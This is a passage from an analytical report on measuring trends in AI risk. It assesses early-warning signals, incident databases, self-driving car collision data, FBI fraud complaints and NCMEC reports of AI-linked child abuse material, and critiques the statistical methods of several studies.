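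In six places, R had mostly risen slowly and the noise was mostly close to a bell curve, as the theory requires. There, variance had an AUC of 0.67 to 0.71, depending on how the team removed the trend, but autocorrelation had an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.53. In the other four places, the AUC for variance was 0.09 to 0.20, so variance usually fell when it should have risen. The best lead time was five days, in Luxembourg, which had about 600,000 people and was testing more than 70,000 a week.

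Even the better results somewhat overstate how well the warning signs work. The period around the crossing ran until five days after it, so some detections weren't early. The team also sorted the places partly by how fast R had risen up to the crossing, which a health agency couldn't have known in advance.

Other COVID-19 studies also had mixed results. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* found that most indicators fell before the second wave in European countries. Its simulations suggest this happened because infections had too little time to settle after the first wave and conditions then changed too quickly. *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves* (O'Brien and Clements, 2021) had more success in 24 countries by combining variance, autocorrelation and skewness, but reliability differed from wave to wave.

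### Conditions that AI indicators rarely meet

The method needs a system that stays close to equilibrium, a driver that changes slowly, and a long series of evenly spaced readings. Most AI indicators meet none of these conditions.

Incident counts, adoption figures and capability scores mostly grow instead of staying near an equilibrium. After the trend is removed, the remaining fluctuations can show how the series recovers only if some force pulls it back to its trend. Growth can also produce a false signal. The AI Incident Database's yearly count rose 2.4-fold from 2023 to 2025, and if incidents are independent, its variance rose by the same factor. A rise in *a* from 0.5 to 0.83 would have increased the variance by as much. On a logarithmic scale the variance fell 2.4-fold, because the random error shrinks relative to the count, so the choice of scale alone determines whether the series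 appears to be approaching a tipping point.

The driver also has to change slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover. Clarke and colleagues (2026) warn that the indicators become less reliable when outside conditions change rapidly, as they do in today's climate. AI capabilities change even faster. If a is 0.9 in a monthly series, half of a disturbance remains after almost seven months. If time horizons double every four months, they more than triple in that time. A major model release is also more like a sudden push from outside than a gradual approach to a threshold, and the method can't predict such pushes.

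Three years of monthly counts provide 36 readings. The simulated population had 40, and rising variance detected only a quarter of its transitions. A capability record with three new readings a year would take about 13 years to reach 40, and its readings would be unevenly spaced. Filling the gaps makes the problem worse because it adds autocorrelation. If the errors are independent and an analyst fills every second month with the average of its neighbors, the autocorrelation rises from zero to 0.67.

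The method would work better on a daily rate that stays near a steady value, such as the share of chatbot conversations that a company's safety filters flag. The company would still have to distinguish real slowing down from the effects of changes to its models and filters, either of which can shift the rate overnight.

### Applications to AI so far

No published study appears to have looked for critical slowing down in AI incident counts, misuse reports, capability scores or adoption figures. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) cites the work of Scheffer and colleagues on critical thresholds but leaves a formal analysis outside its scope. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) proposes an "early-warning signature" for research topics that are about to surge, but bases it on patterns in publication counts rather than on critical slowing down.

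The closest applications concern the training of individual models. In *grokking*, a model's accuracy on new examples jumps long after it has learned its training examples. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) shows that a simple classifier groks near a critical point, where training can stall for a long time, and conjectures that the same holds more widely. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Hennick and Corlouer have used critical slowing down to derive a warning signal for some transitions during training. But Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, lists as an open question whether variance and autocorrelation rise before grokking and similar events.

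Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that studies of such signals haven't measured how much warning the signals give at a fixed false alarm rate. Researchers can measure this in training runs because they can repeat the runs many times and include some in which the ability can't develop. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point, and recorded when each learned to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. The warning sign was the formation of an internal component that the ability depends on, rather than rising variance. It appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, or about 15 percent of the run, while the best rule based on the training loss gave only 50 steps of warning.

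Howe then trained models that could not acquire the ability. In the original artificial language, the component never formed in these models, and the rule gave no false alarms. In a second language, where the component was useful for another purpose, it formed in all ten such models, and the rule gave a false alarm for each. These false alarms disappeared when the rule also required early signs of the ability in the model's behavior.

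## Incident counts

Incident counts are the AI series most like disease surveillance data, because both depend on who notices an event and reports it. The two large public incident collections both start from news stories but turn them into counts in different ways.

### From news story to count

Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes a new event. By mid-2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of them. The incident count therefore depends partly on how much time a fairly small group has.

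The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Several articles about one event count as one incident, and a later lawsuit or recall doesn't add another. The October 2026 edition added or clarified a rule that lets editors record a whole campaign as one incident and also record individual events within it. A deepfake campaign with three well-documented episodes could then produce four records instead of one.

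The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated system. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models examine about 1,000 AI-related events a day and classify around ten as incidents or hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and merges duplicates. But the system adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to become a separate event.

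By mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, and the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. Duplicates can inflate growth as well as totals. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

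The monitor also switched from older machine-learning techniques to language models in November 2024. The OECD is reclassifying the earlier records with the new method. Until it finishes, a growth rate that spans November 2024 compares the output of two classifiers.

### The yearly totals

The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, then 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. As the three-period test showed, these totals are compatible with steady growth of about 55% a year (0.44 in log terms), but also with a moderate speed-up or slowdown.

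The latest figures look faster. Atherton lists 148 records added between May and July 2026, a pace of almost 600 a year. However, many of the events are old. Of the first 122 records in the list, 119 have a date:

| Date of the event | Records |
|---|---|
| May to July 2026 | 41 |
| January to April 2026 | 31 |
| 2025 | 37 |
| Before 2025 | 10 |

Only about a third of these events happened in the same three months that the editors added them. The 37 events from 2025 increase that year's total by a tenth. If nothing else changed, adding all the backdated records would raise the 2024–2025 growth rate from 0.44 to 0.52 and leave the previous year's rate at about 0.44.

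Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the counts for past years keep changing. Even within a single download, the latest year is therefore the least complete. It is better to count each year's incidents the same length of time after the year ends, for example three months. This works as long as the editors search for incidents at a steady pace.

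### Collection, attention and mix

The database took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to limited data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. Such a gap distorts several years of estimates. Suppose the editors caught 20 percent fewer incidents in 2022 than usual, which lowers the logarithm of the count by 0.22. The three-period test gives the middle year a weight of −2 and each outer year a weight of +1. The gap therefore makes growth appear to slow by 0.22 in the test that ends in 2022, speed up by 0.45 in the one centered on 2022, and slow by 0.22 in the one that starts in 2022.

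Media attention also varies. Chen and colleagues found that coverage of robot accidents fell sharply after 2018, which they interpret as a shift in journalists' interests. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites Atherton as saying that the recent rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI. Abraham and colleagues tried to measure this effect for deepfakes and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in Google searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88 percent more recorded incidents. The estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.121), and incidents can also cause searches.

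The mix of incidents has changed as well. According to MIT's incident tracker, systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of reported incidents, and the share involving fraud and scams rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A changing mix can make the total accelerate even when no single category does. Suppose a database has 80 incidents a year in a category that grows at a constant rate of 0.1 a year and 20 in one that grows at a constant 0.9. The total first grows at 0.26 a year. Three years later, the faster category makes up almost three-quarters of the total, which now grows at 0.69.

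An analyst can test each category separately to avoid being misled by changes in the mix, though the counts will be smaller. Shares of the total are a poor substitute, because a category's share can fall while its count rises. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups the OECD's data into 14 themes and classifies each by whether its share of coverage is rising, intermittent or declining. If the total grows at a continuous rate of 0.44 a year (about 55 percent), a theme that loses a fifth of its share in a year still has 24 percent more incidents.

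### New duties to report

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues had found only three places with laws that require AI incidents to be reported. The EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover a handful of leading developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports, so they should have little direct effect on counts based on news, though they may affect them indirectly if a report leads to an investigation that journalists cover.

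A larger break will come if the databases start including official records. The OECD plans to add open submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. Suppose a new source raises the number of incidents by 50% from July 1. The natural log of the yearly total then grows by an extra 0.22 in the first year and an extra 0.18 in the second, before returning to its old growth rate. On a chart, this looks like a two-year acceleration followed by a slowdown.

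At least the date of such a break is known in advance. If each record lists its source, analysts can leave out the new source and continue the old series. Otherwise they can include a jump at that date in their model, but then they cannot separate a real jump at that time from the one caused by the new source.

### Self-driving cars

Compulsory reports also provide a check on the news-based counts. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues treated the collision reports as the best available approximation of the truth and compared them with the AI Incident Database, which listed 75 self-driving car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

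| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts | 0.123 |
| Highest correlation, with the news counts two months later | 0.199 |
| Months that both records place in the same phase | 15.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 9.7% |
| Kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) | 0.062 |
| Change points in the collision reports that the news counts also show | 2 of 5 |

None of the correlations was statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the database alone can't show what phase the risk is in. They are probably right, but the test is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems.

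The correlation would have been low even if the news had covered a constant, random share of collisions, because the monthly counts are small. The database recorded about 0.8 incidents a month in the years with mileage data, while California received about nine collision reports. If the monthly number of collisions had a standard deviation of 5, the expected correlation for such a sample would be about 0.46. The observed correlation was 0.123, with a 95 percent range from about −0.09 to 0.33. The news counts therefore seem to track collisions less well than a constant random sample would, but the shortfall is smaller when measured from 0.46 than from a perfect correlation of 1.

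The phases come from a scheme that Abraham and colleagues adapted from epidemiology. The six phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic (steady at a high level) and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Fixed rules assign each month to a phase based on how far the count is from its average and on its slope over three months. A month counts as rapid expansion if the slope is above 0.05. The counts are small, and one more incident than two months earlier gives a slope of 0.5, ten times the threshold.

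The two records also could not have agreed in 46 of the 85 months. The news counts were zero in those months, which puts them in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", and no month was in that phase according to California's reports. The records agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

Abraham and colleagues also report the period inconsistently. They describe it as January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but give its length as 85 months, and their percentages match 85. An 85-month series starting in January 2019 would end in January 2026, eleven months after their last incident data. If they filled those eleven months with zeros, this would have lowered the agreement and probably the correlation.

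The change points are the least reliable part of the comparison. The collision reports had change points in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The news counts shared those of February 2021 and November 2024 and had another in October 2022. All six dates are a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the program seems to have tested only every fifth month. With 16 possible dates, chance would produce at least two matches about one time in five. Abraham and colleagues also chose the penalty for extra change points partly so that the change points would line up with known events, which makes it harder to treat them as independent findings.

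The clearest evidence against the news counts comes from October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, and a separate analysis of its reports found a break at that point. The news-based measure instead rose by 0.37 standard deviations in the following six months. The rise was not statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a surge in coverage.

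Even the direction of the long-term trend depends on how the analyst dates incidents. Incidents involving self-driving cars rose by about 12 percent a year from 2014 to 2025 (p = 0.007) when counted by the date of the event, but declined when counted by the date of the report.

Abraham and colleagues also divided the incidents by miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024 there were 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate fell by 0.023 a month, but p was 0.274, so chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong more than one time in four. The 95 percent range runs from a fall of about 0.065 a month to a rise of about 0.019. A rise of 0.019 a month would add 0.9 incidents per million miles over the four years. Abraham and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than more danger per mile,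 but the data are too sparse to establish this. The incidents also come from several states, while the miles are only from California.

In a conference abstract, Abraham and colleagues claim that experts reading the same incidents find turning points that the statistics miss. Their experts identified three from the news reports: the first incident with a Waymo car in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its exit in 2023. These readings are sensible and use details that a monthly count omits, but the experts already knew the industry's history. In a fair test, experts would date a change before the official figures are out.

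### Deepfakes and the break of March 2022

No official record exists for deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and tried to remove the effects of exposure and media attention with a regression:

ln μ*ₜ* = α + β₁*t* + β₂*t*² + β₃M*ₜ* + ln E*ₜ*

Here μ*ₜ* is the expected count in month *t*, M*ₜ* is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" and E*ₜ* is an index of exposure. "Excess risk" is ln y*ₜ* − ln μ*ₜ*, where y*ₜ* is the recorded count after nowcasting. A change-point search found a break in March 2022, after which the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its mean for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues interpret this as an irreversible move to an endemic state and link it to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two free programs that swap faces in videos.

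The dates don't fit this explanation. Abraham and colleagues' own list of programs has Roop triggering a viral explosion in 2023, and FaceFusion also appears to date from 2023, so neither can have caused a break in March 2022. The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. When Abraham and colleagues allowed more breaks, they found one in January 2023, when the average rose from 0.7 incidents a month to 6.7.

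The exact month of the break is also uncertain. March 2022 is exactly 60 months after the start of the series, and the other breaks in the deepfake series also fall a multiple of five months after the start. In a check with different exposure indices, the break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. The September date came from the same index settings as the main analysis.

The exposure index is based on stars, which programmers use to bookmark projects on the code-sharing website GitHub. It adds up the stars of eight deepfake programs, halves the weight of each star every 24 months and rescales the result to run from 10 to 100. Stars measure interest among programmers, not how many deepfakes people make, and they leave out commercial apps. The eight programs were the most popular ones in December 2025, so the index may miss tools that were once widespread but later disappeared.

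More seriously, the rescaling fixes the growth of exposure from its lowest to its highest point at exactly tenfold, whatever the true growth was. A range from 1 to 100 would have made it a hundredfold. As with capability scores, a growth rate is meaningless when the scale's zero is arbitrary.

However, the long-term growth of the index hardly affects the excess risk, because the regression also includes *t* and *t*², which absorb any smooth trend. If the logarithm of the index followed a parabola, the excess would be exactly the same as with no index. Only short-term fluctuations in the number of stars affect it. This helps explain why the general result held when the index was changed, but it also means the result can't show whether harm per unit of exposure rose.

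The analysis measures how far the counts depart from a smooth curve. These departures roughly cancel out over the whole record, so years below the curve must be offset by years above it. The three segments averaged −0.05 for 40 months, −0.83 for 20 months and +0.43 for 43 months, which sum to almost zero when weighted by length. The long plateau after March 2022 is therefore partly a product of the method. The formula is also undefined for months without incidents, which were most months before 2022, so the early results depend on how the analyst fills in those months.

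The regression coefficient β₂ tests acceleration more directly, and its estimate is 0.068 (p = 0.055). If *t* is in years, the growth rate of incidents relative to exposure rose by about 0.14 each year, which would be a substantial acceleration. But unlike the excess risk, β₂ depends fully on how the exposure index grows, so a different rescaling would change it.

Small numbers also affect Abraham and colleagues' conclusion about policy. They report that a change in TikTok's rules in August 2020 significantly reduced the risk, by 1.78 standard deviations. They compared the three months before the change with the three months after it. The database was recording about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so each period contained roughly one incident.

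### Harm compared with exposure

Mengesha and colleagues avoid fitting a curve to monthly counts. They compare two periods, usually consecutive years, and estimate the total harm and the total exposure in each. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per exposure is rising. The two directions together give one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
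| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A case is "unclassifiable" if the evidence can't support an estimate or the trend is too close to flat. Among the paper's examples, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and most deliberate misuse were unclassifiable.

Their main case is the one on chatbots and self-harm described earlier. There is no direct count of the relevant conversations, so they estimated the number. They first used ChatGPT's published user figures and its market share to estimate that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that 0.15 percent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to every chatbot, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

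The harmful share is based on OpenAI's tests of how often its models responded badly. The assumed share was 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October, as newer models replaced older ones. That gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On these estimates, harm per conversation fell while exposure rose, so the trajectory is "mitigating".

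Repeating the calculation month by month gives about 650,000 harmful conversations in July 2025 and about 130,000 in December. On these assumptions, total harm rose until the summer and then fell by 80 percent, although the yearly totals show an increase. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a change of direction within a period.

To express their uncertainty, they treat each of the four estimates as a range. They assume with 95 percent confidence that the harm figures are off by at most a factor of 2 and the exposure figures by at most a factor of 1.5. A computer then draws many sets of random values from these ranges and classifies 58.6 percent of the sets as "mitigating", 31.6 percent as "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent as "escalating".

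On the same assumptions, the probability that harm per conversation fell is higher than the 58.6 percent. About 82 percent of the draws show a fall larger than the 5 percent band that Mengesha and colleagues treat as flat, and about 14 percent show a rise larger than that. They subtract the smaller share from the larger, treat the difference, about 68 percent, as the part they can classify, and label the rest "unclassifiable". This is cautious, but readers could easily conclude that the direction is more uncertain than the inputs imply.

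The ranges are judgments, and they rest on the assumption that errors in harm and exposure are independent. But both figures come from the same user numbers, so if those are too high, both figures are too high by the same factor and the ratio doesn't change. The estimated fall in harm per conversation depends mainly on OpenAI's tests of its own models. These tests used especially difficult conversations, and other chatbots may not have improved at the same pace. If chatbots with a third of the traffic hadn't improved at all, harm per conversation would have fallen by about 30 percent instead of 45. The finding that it fell is therefore fairly robust for the average user, but it could still be wrong for teenagers on companion apps, who feature in many of the best-known cases.

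### Do trends resist bias?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels because stable biases cancel. The Cruise case shows that a bias may not stay stable. The share of events that reached the news rose just as the number of collisions fell, and the same accident caused both changes. Averaging over a year would smooth out some of these surges in coverage, but it wouldn't help if attention stayed high.

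Their own study of self-driving cars uses a more consistent record, the reports of certain crashes that US regulators require from companies nationwide. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation that depends on Waymo's share of the industry, but the rate fell under both of the study's estimates of that share, to 4.4 at 49 percent and to 7.5 at 68 percent. The compulsory reports cover about 1,500 crashes and give a much clearer answer than the 39 news-based incidents did.

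The chatbot case suggests how unstable the reporting rate can be. Matching records in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold from 2024 to 2025, while estimated harm rose 1.7-fold. If the estimate is right, the ratio of records to harm rose 3.6-fold in one year, which added 1.28 to a true growth rate of 0.51. Part of that increase came from safety tests and general warnings that the database counts as incidents. If the ratio stays at its new level in 2026, the growth rate of recorded cases will drop by 1.28 even if harm keeps growing as fast as before.

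## Misuse reports

Counts of deliberate misuse depend on how hard someone looks, even more than accident counts do, because attackers hide what they do and their failed attempts go unreported.

The number of abusive accounts found can grow just because a company searches more. Suppose a company has ten investigators, each of whom finds ten abusive accounts a year out of many thousands. If it hires another investigator for every 20 accounts found, the count will go from 100 to 150 and then to 225. That's a growth rate of 0.41 a year with no change in misuse. If the company then installs an automated filter that finds ten times as many accounts, the growth rate will jump too, and the record will show an acceleration.

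Efforts to detect misuse can also fail to keep up with a real increase. Skilled attackers learn from bans what gave them away, and attackers who switch to models on their own computers no longer appear in any AI company's records.

### Threat reports by AI companies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic investigate abuse of their own models and publish some of their findings, which Mengesha and colleagues summarize. In 2024, OpenAI and Google described attackers who used chatbots for phishing and for debugging malware, mostly to save time. In 2025, Google observed the first malware that used a language model as part of its operation. That November, Anthropic disclosed the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran with little human intervention.

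A list of first cases shows what attackers can do, but not how often they do it. The most useful count comes from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which uses Anthropic's data on 793 confirmed attackers who broke the company's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and the most active with 40 to 50.

This is a single reading, so it has no slope yet. A higher number next year could mean more attackers, more Anthropic users or better detection. The median number of techniques per attacker may be a better measure to track, because it stays the same if Anthropic catches twice as many attackers of the same kind. It would still shift if a new filter mainly caught minor offenders.

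News coverage is only a weak check on these reports. Booth notes that reports of malicious use in the AI Incident Database have risen eightfold since 2022, but more than a third of all incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Stories about a scam usually name the platform where it appeared, not the tool that produced it, so analysts can't match them to cases an AI company has found.

### Complaints to the FBI

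The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects complaints from victims of online crime. Its report for 2025 was the first to count complaints that mention AI separately. According to PPC Land, there were 22,364 such complaints, with losses of more than $893 million. They made up about 2 percent of all complaints. The total rose from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

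The center publishes each year's figures the following April. The first growth rate for AI-related complaints will therefore come in April 2027 and the first change in that rate in April 2028, unless the FBI searches older complaints for the same references to AI.

The count includes only victims who realize that AI played a part and say so. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI thinks the figures may be too low. Victims are least likely to recognize the most convincing fakes, so the count could fall further below the true number as the technology improves. Publicity raises the count by prompting more victims to mention AI. If the share who mention it rose from 20 to 30 percent in a year, that would add 0.41 to the growth rate.

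### Reports of child abuse material

When online companies become aware of child sexual abuse material, US law requires them to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Since 2023, NCMEC has counted the reports that involve generative AI. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 such reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025.

NCMEC's reporting form has a single checkbox for generative AI, and companies use it for different things. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* lists newly generated material, text prompts that ask for it, known abuse images that users upload with a prompt, and known images that companies find in their training data. When NCMEC released figures for the first half of 2025, many news reports nevertheless described a flood of AI-generated images.

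In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had filed hundreds of thousands of the reports after scanning its models' training data (reproduced in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

NCMEC's figures confirm that Amazon's AI division filed 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports. In a letter to the US Senate, Amazon (2026) put its total at 1,098,047 and said that human reviewers had found 99.6 percent to be false positives. The reviewers confirmed that 4,376 concerned abuse material, and Amazon retracted the rest.

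To recompute the growth without Amazon, an analyst has to remove its reports from the 2024 total as well. According to Pfefferkorn, Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year. The table is based on the assumptions that Amazon marked all of them as AI-related and filed none in 2023.

| NCMEC reports involving generative AI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth rate, 2023–2024 | Growth rate, 2024–2025 | Change |
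|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 4,700 | 67,000 | 1,500,000 | 2.66 | 3.11 | +0.45 |
| Amazon removed from 2025 only | 4,700 | 67,000 | 400,000 | 2.66 | 1.79 | −0.87 |
| Amazon removed from both years | 4,700 | 36,200 | 400,000 | 2.04 | 2.40 | +0.36 |

On these assumptions, removing Amazon from 2025 alone makes growth appear to slow when it didn't. With Amazon removed from both years, the count still rose elevenfold in 2025 and growth still accelerated. By the three-period test, random noise would give the change a standard error of only about 0.02.

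The uncertainty comes from how companies report. If Amazon marked fewer than about 23,600 of its 2024 reports as AI-related, the acceleration becomes a slowdown. The other companies' reports also rose very unevenly. These companies filed about 105,000 in the first half of 2025, including 75,000 from OpenAI, which leaves about 295,000 for the second half. A single new reporter, or a new filter at an existing one, could explain much of that increase.

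NCMEC divides the 2025 reports, other than Amazon's, as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports (at least) |
|---|---|
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Users who tried to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
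| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | 133,000 |

These add up to 330,000, about 70,000 short of the total. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) says that NCMEC couldn't determine the role of AI in more than 200,000 reports, which would close the gap. In that case, half of the reports from companies other than Amazon don't show what AI had to do with the offense.

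Pfefferkorn concluded in January that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's breakdown is not enough to confirm or refute this, because there is no comparable breakdown for 2024 and the growth rate of any single category is therefore unknown. The level of misuse is serious, with more than 180,000 reports concerning people who possessed, made or tried to make such material.

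A new round of headlines still appeared in November 2026, such as IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026). The figure comes from the research institute Childlight, which compared 4,700 reports in 2023 with more than 400,000 in 2025. Comparing two years gives an average growth rate, here 2.2 a year, but can't show whether growth sped up. Childlight warned that reporting practices can make the figures misleading.

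### One company, one law

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC show how much a single company's numbers can change. TechStory gives 947 reports for the first half of 2024 and 75,027 for the first half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026. The logarithmic growth rate therefore fell from 4.37 in the first year to 0.52 in the second.

User growth can't explain all of the 79-fold rise in reports in the first year, since ChatGPT's weekly audience only about doubled during 2024. Part of the rise comes from counting reports rather than pieces of content. The reports for early 2024 covered 3,252 pieces of content, or more than three each, while those for early 2025 covered slightly less than one each, so the amount of reported content rose 23-fold. OpenAI also notes that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content. Better detection and new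 product features probably account for much of the remaining rise.

The later growth of 0.52 looks more like a result of increased use. ChatGPT's audience roughly doubled over the same period, so reports per user probably fell slightly. Extending the early 2025 growth rate for another year would have given a forecast of about six million reports.

Laws can have a similar effect. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* shows that, counting cases with and without AI, reports of online enticement of children rose by 158 percent in 2025 and reports of child sex trafficking by 323 percent. A 2024 law had required companies to report both. NCMEC says the trafficking figures are becoming more realistic, which means much of the rise was abuse that companies had previously not reported.

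The AI series will probably break again in 2026, this time downward. Amazon says it has greatly reduced its false positives. If its reports nearly disappear and all other reports double to 800,000, a log growth rate of 0.69 a year, the total will still fall by almost half. NCMEC is also preparing a more detailed reporting system, which could shift many reports between categories.

### Three cases of intentional harm

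Mengesha and colleagues tried to compare harm with exposure for three kinds of deliberate misuse. In each case, they lacked the total number of attacks, including failed ones.

The first case was data breaches after AI-enabled cyberattacks on financial firms with at least 1,000 employees. The researchers used Verizon's breach reports for the 12 months to October 2024 and the following 12 months. Breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall to noise and to changes in which organizations gave Verizon data. Among breaches where the firm's size was known, the share at large firms dropped from 42 to 12 percent, which supports this explanation because such a change is hard to attribute to attackers.

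Verizon's figures also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now use AI, which is plausible but leaves no way to measure its spread among attackers. They rated both harm and exposure as unclassifiable.

The estimate for deepfake investment scams started with FBI complaints about investment fraud of all kinds, which rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, a growth rate of 0.42. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. A study of surveys from 2005 to 2017 found that 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If that share had risen to 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, the increase would account for half of the growth in complaints.

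The evidence on attempted scams was even weaker. Cybersecurity companies reported increases ranging from fourfold in one year to 1,300 percent in another, but they counted different kinds of deepfakes in different places. Such counts probably also grow when a company gains customers or improves its detection. Mengesha and colleagues thought attempts had more likely than not grown faster than losses, which would mean less harm per attempt, but they left this case unclassified too.

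Fraud with cloned voices could be classified, but only by using everyone who might be targeted as the measure of exposure. The paper's discussion calls this measure "a rather weak denominator", and its appendix doesn't include the calculation. The population at risk hardly changes from year to year, so dividing by it leaves the growth rate almost the same. If fraud losses double because criminals make twice as many calls, harm per exposure also appears to double, although each call is no more harmful than before.

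### What would make a rise informative

The most direct solution is to keep the detection effort constant. An AI company could examine a random sample of conversations every month with the same filter and reviewer instructions. When it adopts a better filter, it could run the old and new filters on the same stored sample to measure how much the switch changes the count. The samples would have to be large. If one conversation in 10,000 involves misuse, a million conversations a year would yield about 100 cases, and with three years of data the company could detect only a change in the growth rate of about 0.7 or more. With ten million conversations a year, it could detect a change of about 0.2.

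NCMEC could do something similar with the files it already reviews. Its staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while companies labeled only about 11,000. The companies' count could therefore rise 14-fold just because they became as thorough as NCMEC. The staff's labels are a better basis for a trend, especially as a share of all files reviewed, because one organization makes them all. NCMEC labeled 14.6 million files in 2025, but its published figure for AI-generated files combines all three years.

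Following a fixed panel of companies that reported every year removes the effect of companies joining or leaving. An analyst would calculate each company's growth rate and take the median, which would hardly change if one company filed a million reports. But a company in the panel can still change how it searches or counts, as OpenAI's figures show. A panel also misses new services, where much of the new misuse may occur.

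Victim surveys don't depend on who chooses to complain. If 2 percent of adults lose money to online fraud in a year, a survey of 10,000 adults would include about 200 victims, and three such yearly surveys could detect a change of about 0.5 in the growth rate. The questions should cover the fraud itself, because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) provides estimates of this kind for child sexual exploitation in three regions. Measuring a change in the growth rate would take at least three rounds with the same questions in the same places.

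Until such data exist, the best available test is whether data streams with different biases agree. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, counts images that its own analysts identify, so its count doesn't depend on reports from AI companies. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The 40% figure understates the increase because it compares six months with twelve. The monthly average rose 2.8-fold.

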